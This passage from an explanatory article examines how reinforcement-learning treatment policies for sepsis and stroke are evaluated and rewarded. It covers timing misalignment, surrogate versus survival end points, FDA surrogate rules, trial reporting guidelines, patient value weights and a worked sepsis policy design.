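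Rhee's results do not rule out a benefit from the learned policy. The interval around +0.0025 includes small benefits, and Rhee estimates that subtracting prognosis could remove up to 27% of a true effect. Sequential learning also had little scope to help, because 98.3% of the features in the state barely changed between the two decisions. The Rankin score may also be a poor measure of these drugs' effects, because their main purpose is to prevent another stroke. But a separate analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in recurrent ischaemic stroke (stroke caused by a blocked artery) for any of the three treatment comparisons.

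### When the record is out of step

Fixed time blocks can put causes and effects in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:30, and the pressure is back to normal by 10:00. If the block runs from 8:00 to 12:00, its average pressure will look nearly normal. A dataset that pairs this average with the dose from the same block will show a patient with nearly normal pressure who received a vasopressor and did well, even though the pressure was nearly normal partly because of the drug.

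A policy that has to choose a dose at 8:00 does not yet have the average of measurements from the next four hours. Shengpu Tang's group at Emory found this kind of timing misalignment in most sepsis studies, and neither importance sampling nor fitted Q-evaluation will reveal it if the test data have the same problem. The usual remedy is to build the state only from measurements taken before the treatment decision.

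Even correctly aligned blocks may be too coarse. Sun and Tang (2026) note in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that most studies of this problem use four-hour steps, which may misrepresent how a patient's condition changes. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Shorter steps reduce the distortion but mean more decisions per stay, so fewer complete stays will match any new policy and importance sampling becomes less reliable.

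Clinicians also make decisions at irregular intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial published in 2026, found that policies trained on regular time steps adapted poorly when the intervals between decisions varied. Standard retrospective evaluation on data with the same regular steps could not detect this weakness. The study recommends keeping the natural intervals and warns that falsely optimistic evaluations could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early.

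### Testing a policy on new patients

A *prospective* test follows patients from the time the system makes its recommendations. In the most cautious version, the system runs in a hospital without showing clinicians its output. This would expose many timing errors, because the system can use only measurements that have already arrived. It would also show how often the policy disagrees with clinicians and whether doctors consider those disagreements dangerous. But patients still receive the treatment their clinicians choose, so this version cannot measure how the policy would affect survival.

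To measure the effect of giving a learned policy's recommendations to clinicians, researchers have to randomise patients or hospitals to care with or without them and compare clinical end points. Such a trial also captures how often clinicians follow the advice, which retrospective evaluation normally ignores. The evaluations by Gottesman, Lee and Rhee all used existing records, so none of them measured this effect.

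The size of the claimed benefit determines whether such a trial is practical. If Rhee's +0.0025 came entirely from the Rankin score, it would be an improvement of 0.015 points on the seven-level scale. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the earlier formula for continuous outcomes gives about 200,000 patients per arm. At the other extreme, Tan and colleagues estimated that DeepEN, their tube-feeding policy, would reduce hospital mortality by four percentage points. A trial would need only about 1,600 patients per arm to detect that.

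## How should the choice between an end point and a surrogate be justified?

When a trial large enough to measure survival is out of reach, developers have to choose between a noisy estimate of the right outcome and a precise estimate of a substitute. Statisticians can put both kinds of error on one scale:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the same study. Variance, the square of the standard error, measures how much the result changes by chance from one repetition to the next.

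### Bias and chance error in the same trial

Suppose a trial has 10,000 patients in each arm, and true mortality is 2.0% with usual care and 1.8% with a new treatment. Counting deaths gives an unbiased estimate of the 0.2-point difference, with a standard error of

√[(0.0196 + 0.0177) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points.

The chance error is almost as large as the effect, so the trial would have only about an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. Now suppose researchers predict the difference in deaths from a surrogate, with a standard error of 0.05 points. In percentage points, this estimate has the lower total error if

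bias² + 0.05² < 0.193²

which holds for any bias below about 0.19 points. The surrogate could credit an almost useless drug with saving two lives per 1,000 patients, and it would still have the lower mean squared error.

A lower total error therefore does not make a surrogate safe. Suppose the treatment raises mortality from 2.0% to 2.05%, but the surrogate on average predicts a fall of 0.10 percentage points. The bias is 0.15 points, and the typical error (root mean squared error) is 0.16 points, compared with 0.20 for counting deaths. Yet the surrogate would make the harmful treatment look beneficial in about 98% of trials, compared with about 40% for counting deaths. Around half of the surrogate-based trials would also show a statistically significant benefit. The direct estimate is often wrong too, but its wide confidence interval shows how uncertain it is.

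The case for using the end point is stronger in a larger trial, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the surrogate's bias. In the table, both standard errors are assumed to shrink at the same rate.

| Patients per arm | Standard error, counting deaths | Standard error, surrogate | Bias at which the surrogate loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
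| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

With a bias of 0.10 points, counting deaths becomes more accurate at about 35,000 patients per arm.

Researchers can also average the two estimates. If their errors are independent, the most accurate average gives the surrogate a weight of

V / (V + v + b²)

where V is the variance of the direct estimate, v the variance of the surrogate-based one and b the bias. With a bias of 0.10 points, the surrogate gets 75% of the weight at 10,000 patients per arm and 27% at 100,000.

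Nobody knows b, so a developer can't simply subtract it. The best guide to its size is how far surrogate-based predictions missed the real effect in earlier trials of similar treatments. Without such trials, the claim that a surrogate has the lower total error is a guess. A policy that optimises the surrogate makes the problem worse because it favours the actions whose benefits the surrogate most overestimates.

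### Survival, physiology or both

Researchers who design rewards disagree about the same trade-off. Xu and colleagues divide clinical rewards into those based on the final outcome, those based on changes in the patient's condition, and combinations of the two. They trained policies with each type on the same patients. In sepsis, the policy trained on the combined reward had an estimated value of −17.7, far better than the policy trained on survival alone and somewhat worse than the one trained on SOFA alone. In ventilation, the combined reward did about as well as physiology alone, and in kidney replacement the results for the three rewards were too close to distinguish. But these values do not measure survival, so they cannot show which policy would save the most patients.

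The best argument for rewarding survival alone is that its main error is noise, which data from more patients can reduce. This choice suits conditions with frequent early deaths, complete records and few decisions. It also suits a new class of drug, for which no trial has yet linked a surrogate to survival. With too little data, however, it may lead to what Xu and colleagues call "superstitious learning", in which a policy learns to favor a treatment because a patient who received it happened to do well. They also warn of a "Pyrrhic victory", meaning survival achieved through aggressive treatment.

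They draw on an evolutionary view of learning to argue that survival should be an outside test and not part of the reward. Animals eat because they are hungry, although natural selection depends on whether they leave offspring. An algorithm might likewise learn more from blood pressure or lactate than from deaths.

Using a measurement as the reward works best when the measurement is what treatment has to correct. For example, a policy for replacing potassium could reasonably learn from blood potassium levels, as long as the reward also penalised levels that were too high. Using the SOFA score is much harder to defend because it changes with the vasopressor dose.

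The outside check on survival also has to determine which reward is chosen. Xu and colleagues choose rewards by balancing three measures, only one of which involves survival. In sepsis, a reward that GPT-5 wrote in a single attempt correlated more strongly with the survival measure than medR's reward did (0.73 against 0.68), but it scored lower on the measure of efficient treatment (0.50 against 0.69). A selection rule that balances the measures could therefore reject the reward that tracks survival best.

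Shirali and colleagues take the third position, using proxies to rule out treatments and survival to choose among the rest. In their sepsis simulator, policies trained this way outperformed policies trained only on the final reward for discharge or death, at every pruning strength they tested, and reached high returns sooner. The approach suits problems with enough deaths to rank a few treatments but not 25. Their sepsis records fit that description, since about a quarter of the stays ended in death within 90 days. However, a proxy may rule out the best treatment before survival is considered.

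For septic shock, the easiest choice to defend is survival as the main objective, with any surrogate secondary to it, since deaths are frequent but each depends on many decisions. A single choice between two fluids may not need a surrogate. In preventive care, deaths may come decades later, so developers often have to use physiological measures and justify them with evidence from trials outside their own data.

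### How the FDA accepts a surrogate

Drug regulators have had to decide for decades which surrogates to accept. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three levels of evidence:

- A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation.
- A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale from disease mechanisms or epidemiology, but too little clinical data to count as validated.
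- A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

Systolic blood pressure is a validated surrogate for stroke because many trials of different drugs showed that lowering it reduced the risk of stroke. According to the same page, 45% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved based on a surrogate.

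Under US law, the type of drug approval a surrogate can support depends on the strength of the evidence behind it. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval, and one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval. Accelerated approval gives patients with serious diseases earlier access to a drug while its maker collects further evidence.

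The law also requires the agency to publish the surrogates it has relied on. Each entry in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* names a disease, a group of patients, a surrogate, a type of approval and a drug mechanism. In the entry for distributive shock, a condition in which blood vessels widen too much and whose most common form is septic shock, blood pressure can support traditional approval of two classes of drug that include the usual vasopressors. The entry would not cover the experimental drug 546C88, which raised both blood pressure and mortality, because it works by a different mechanism.

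The FDA decides case by case whether a developer may use a surrogate listed in its table, depending on the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism and the other treatments available. It updates the table every six months. If a surrogate supported an accelerated approval but later trials failed to show the expected benefit, the agency stops accepting it for that use and leaves it out of the table.

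A surrogate that the FDA accepts for drug approval may still be a bad reward for a policy that chooses doses. An approval trial tests whether a drug improves the surrogate at doses chosen in advance, while the policy would use the surrogate to choose the dose. The FDA accepts HbA1c, the blood test for average blood sugar, as a surrogate for glucose-lowering drugs in 10- to 18-year-olds with type 2 diabetes. In the ACCORD trial, doctors lowered HbA1c further than usual in high-risk adults, and more of them died than under standard treatment.

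### How strong is the evidence behind the table?

Joshua Wallach, an epidemiologist at Emory University, led a review of 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. His team searched for meta-analyses that measured how closely treatment effects on each surrogate matched effects on any clinical outcome. It found none for 22 of the 37 surrogates (59%), according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says*.

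According to FDAnews, the FDA has called such meta-analyses the minimum evidence for approval. *Confirming Hope*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says officials described them as the usual minimum for traditional approval. Other evidence may support a surrogate that lacks a meta-analysis, but readers of the table cannot tell which surrogates have that support. Wallach told MDedge that the table lacks a "key column" giving the evidence for each surrogate. The Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to publish the strength of that evidence, because drug developers tend to read a listing as acceptance.

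Cancer researchers have done more validation studies, with mixed results. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review in which the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of surrogates and 0.85 or more for only 23%.

AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports that many of the confirmatory trials that follow accelerated approval still rely heavily on surrogates. A drug can therefore move from accelerated to regular approval without a trial showing that patients live longer or feel better.

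The FDA's surrogate rules apply to drugs and biological products, not to measurements that developers use as rewards or labels for AI systems. The rules therefore would not stop a developer from training a treatment policy on a measurement that the FDA would not accept as evidence for a drug. Separate rules for medical devices cover much clinical software. Developers can still follow the structure of the FDA's surrogate table by stating the disease, the patients and the class of treatment for which the surrogate has support.

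### What trials should report

Recent guidance by Manyara and colleagues sets out 11 items for reporting randomised trials whose primary outcome is a surrogate. It applies to trials of any intervention, including AI systems. Researchers should state which outcome the surrogate replaces, why they chose that surrogate, and how well evidence supports it for this treatment, disease and population. They should also explain whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms, and how they plan to check the result against the real outcome.

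The guidance gives the example of renal denervation, which lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidneys. A trial of the procedure could cite a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure were associated with fewer strokes and deaths. Manyara and colleagues say the report should add that nobody has yet shown that the link holds for denervation. A trial of an AI system that adjusts blood pressure drugs would need a similar caveat if the system used doses or combinations that those trials hadn't tested.

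Another item is whether researchers chose the sample size to detect a change in the surrogate large enough to predict a benefit. Otherwise, a trial may be big enough to show that a system reduces time with low blood pressure by two minutes, when no evidence suggests that this reduction helps patients.

A companion guideline for trial plans, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, has nine items. Researchers who follow it also report which other surrogates they considered. This disclosure is useful for learned policies, whose developers may try dozens of rewards and publish one. The guideline encourages researchers to record the real outcome even when the trial is too small to detect a difference in it, because later studies can pool the data to validate the surrogate or find harms.

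Both guidelines ask researchers to say whether they told participants that the trial would measure a surrogate. Neither team found a published example, so each adapted one with the help of patients.

The guidance recommends that researchers disclose their choices but does not require a better design. It also covers only the trial's outcome, not the reward used to train the system. A trial could measure survival, and its report could follow every item without mentioning that the policy was trained with a reward based on SOFA scores. Developers should also report the reward, its weights and the alternatives they rejected.

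### Who should choose the weights?

Some weights in a reward depend on facts, such as how much a rise in lactate changes the risk of death, which trials and records can help estimate. Other weights express value judgments, such as how bad severe disability is compared with death. Better data cannot settle these judgments, and developers have no special authority to settle them.

In medR, for example, a language model wrote the formula that subtracts a penalty for intensive treatment. The penalty combines the physical harm of treatment, which researchers can study, with how much a patient minds being treated, which only patients can judge.

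Suppose treatment A leads to full recovery in 80% of patients, severe disability in 5% and death in 15%. With treatment B, the figures are 70%, 20% and 10%. A reward for survival favours B. Now give full recovery a value of 1, death a value of 0 and severe disability a value u:

value of A = 0.80 + 0.05u

value of B = 0.70 + 0.20u

B is better only if u is above 0.67. To find her value of u, a patient can imagine living with the disability and being offered a cure that might kill her. If she would accept at most a 20% risk of death, her u is 0.8 and she should have B. Someone who would accept up to a 50% risk has a u of 0.5 and should have A. A policy trained on the average of their two values, 0.65, would give both of them A.

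One way to avoid this is to estimate survival, disability and treatment burden separately, then apply the patient's weights when making the decision. The first stage of Shirali and colleagues' pruning method already learns a separate value for each reward, although those values are approximate.

Many patients in septic shock cannot answer questions. Doctors can ask relatives or consult earlier written wishes, and a hospital can set default weights together with people who have survived intensive care. If plausible weights lead to different recommendations, the system should show the doctor each option and its expected outcomes. Individual preferences are not enough when patients compete for a scarce resource. The weight given to a failed liver transplant also affects the next person on the waiting list, so it needs a public decision.

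### A worked justification for a sepsis policy

Suppose a developer wants a policy that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours for adults in septic shock. The goal is survival at 90 days, so the reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. To speed up learning, the developer adds a potential-based blood pressure bonus that cancels out by the end of the stay.

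The causal argument is that very low pressure deprives organs of blood, and vasopressors raise pressure by narrowing the vessels. But narrowing can also reduce blood flow, so a higher pressure is not always better. The potential should rise with mean pressure up to 65 mmHg and stay constant above that. The patient state given to the policy should include the current vasopressor dose, so the algorithm can distinguish a patient who is recovering from one whose pressure depends on the drug.

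The FDA accepts blood pressure as a surrogate for the usual vasopressors in distributive shock, which supports using them to correct dangerously low pressure but is little help in choosing between two doses that both correct it. A vasopressor with a new mechanism would need its own justification. For fluids, the FEAST trial found that boluses resolved shock in more children but also led to more deaths. The developer should therefore limit fluid to amounts that trials in similar adults have tested against clinical outcomes, and should not use improved blood pressure to justify giving more.

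Blood pressure does not capture several possible harms, including dangerous heart rhythms, loss of blood flow to the fingers or gut, fluid in the lungs, and disability after discharge. The developer should list these harms before training and record each one in any later trial.

The developer can test sensitivity to the bonus weight by retraining the policy with the bonus halved, doubled and removed. In theory, a bonus that cancels out leaves the best policy unchanged, so if the retrained policies disagree, the records are too limited to settle the choice. The system should make no recommendation where the policies differ by more than one dose level. The value weights need a different test, because changing the value of disability can rightly change which treatment is best.

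Developers should reserve one end point that they don't use to train policies or choose among them. The ability to live independently at six months would be a good choice because it matters to patients and could reveal harm that the survival reward misses. Testing the policy then requires a randomised trial with new patients. If 90-day mortality is 40% with usual care and the developer hopes to reduce it to 37%, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 4,100 patients per arm.

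The hospitals need a stopping rule before the first recommendation reaches a doctor. For example, they could compare deaths after every 1,000 patients per arm and suspend the system if mortality is more than 2.5 standard errors higher with the policy. This threshold is about 5.5 percentage points at the first check and 2.7 at the fourth. If the policy caused four extra deaths per 100 patients, the rule would have only about a 25% chance of stopping it at the first check, but at least an 87% chance of stopping it by the fourth. A lower threshold would catch harm sooner but would also stop more good policies by chance.

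The developer should have a separate rule for when to revise the reward. If the policy improves blood pressure but the trial rules out a worthwhile reduction in deaths, the bonus for blood pressure is no longer justified, and the developer should retrain without it and test the new policy. The developer should also review the reward when hospitals adopt a new drug, admit a different mix of patients or change their usual care. After the trial there is no control group, so a gradual loss of benefit would be hard to detect. Hospitals could partly solve this by introducing each major update at different sites in random order and comparing deaths at sites with and without it.
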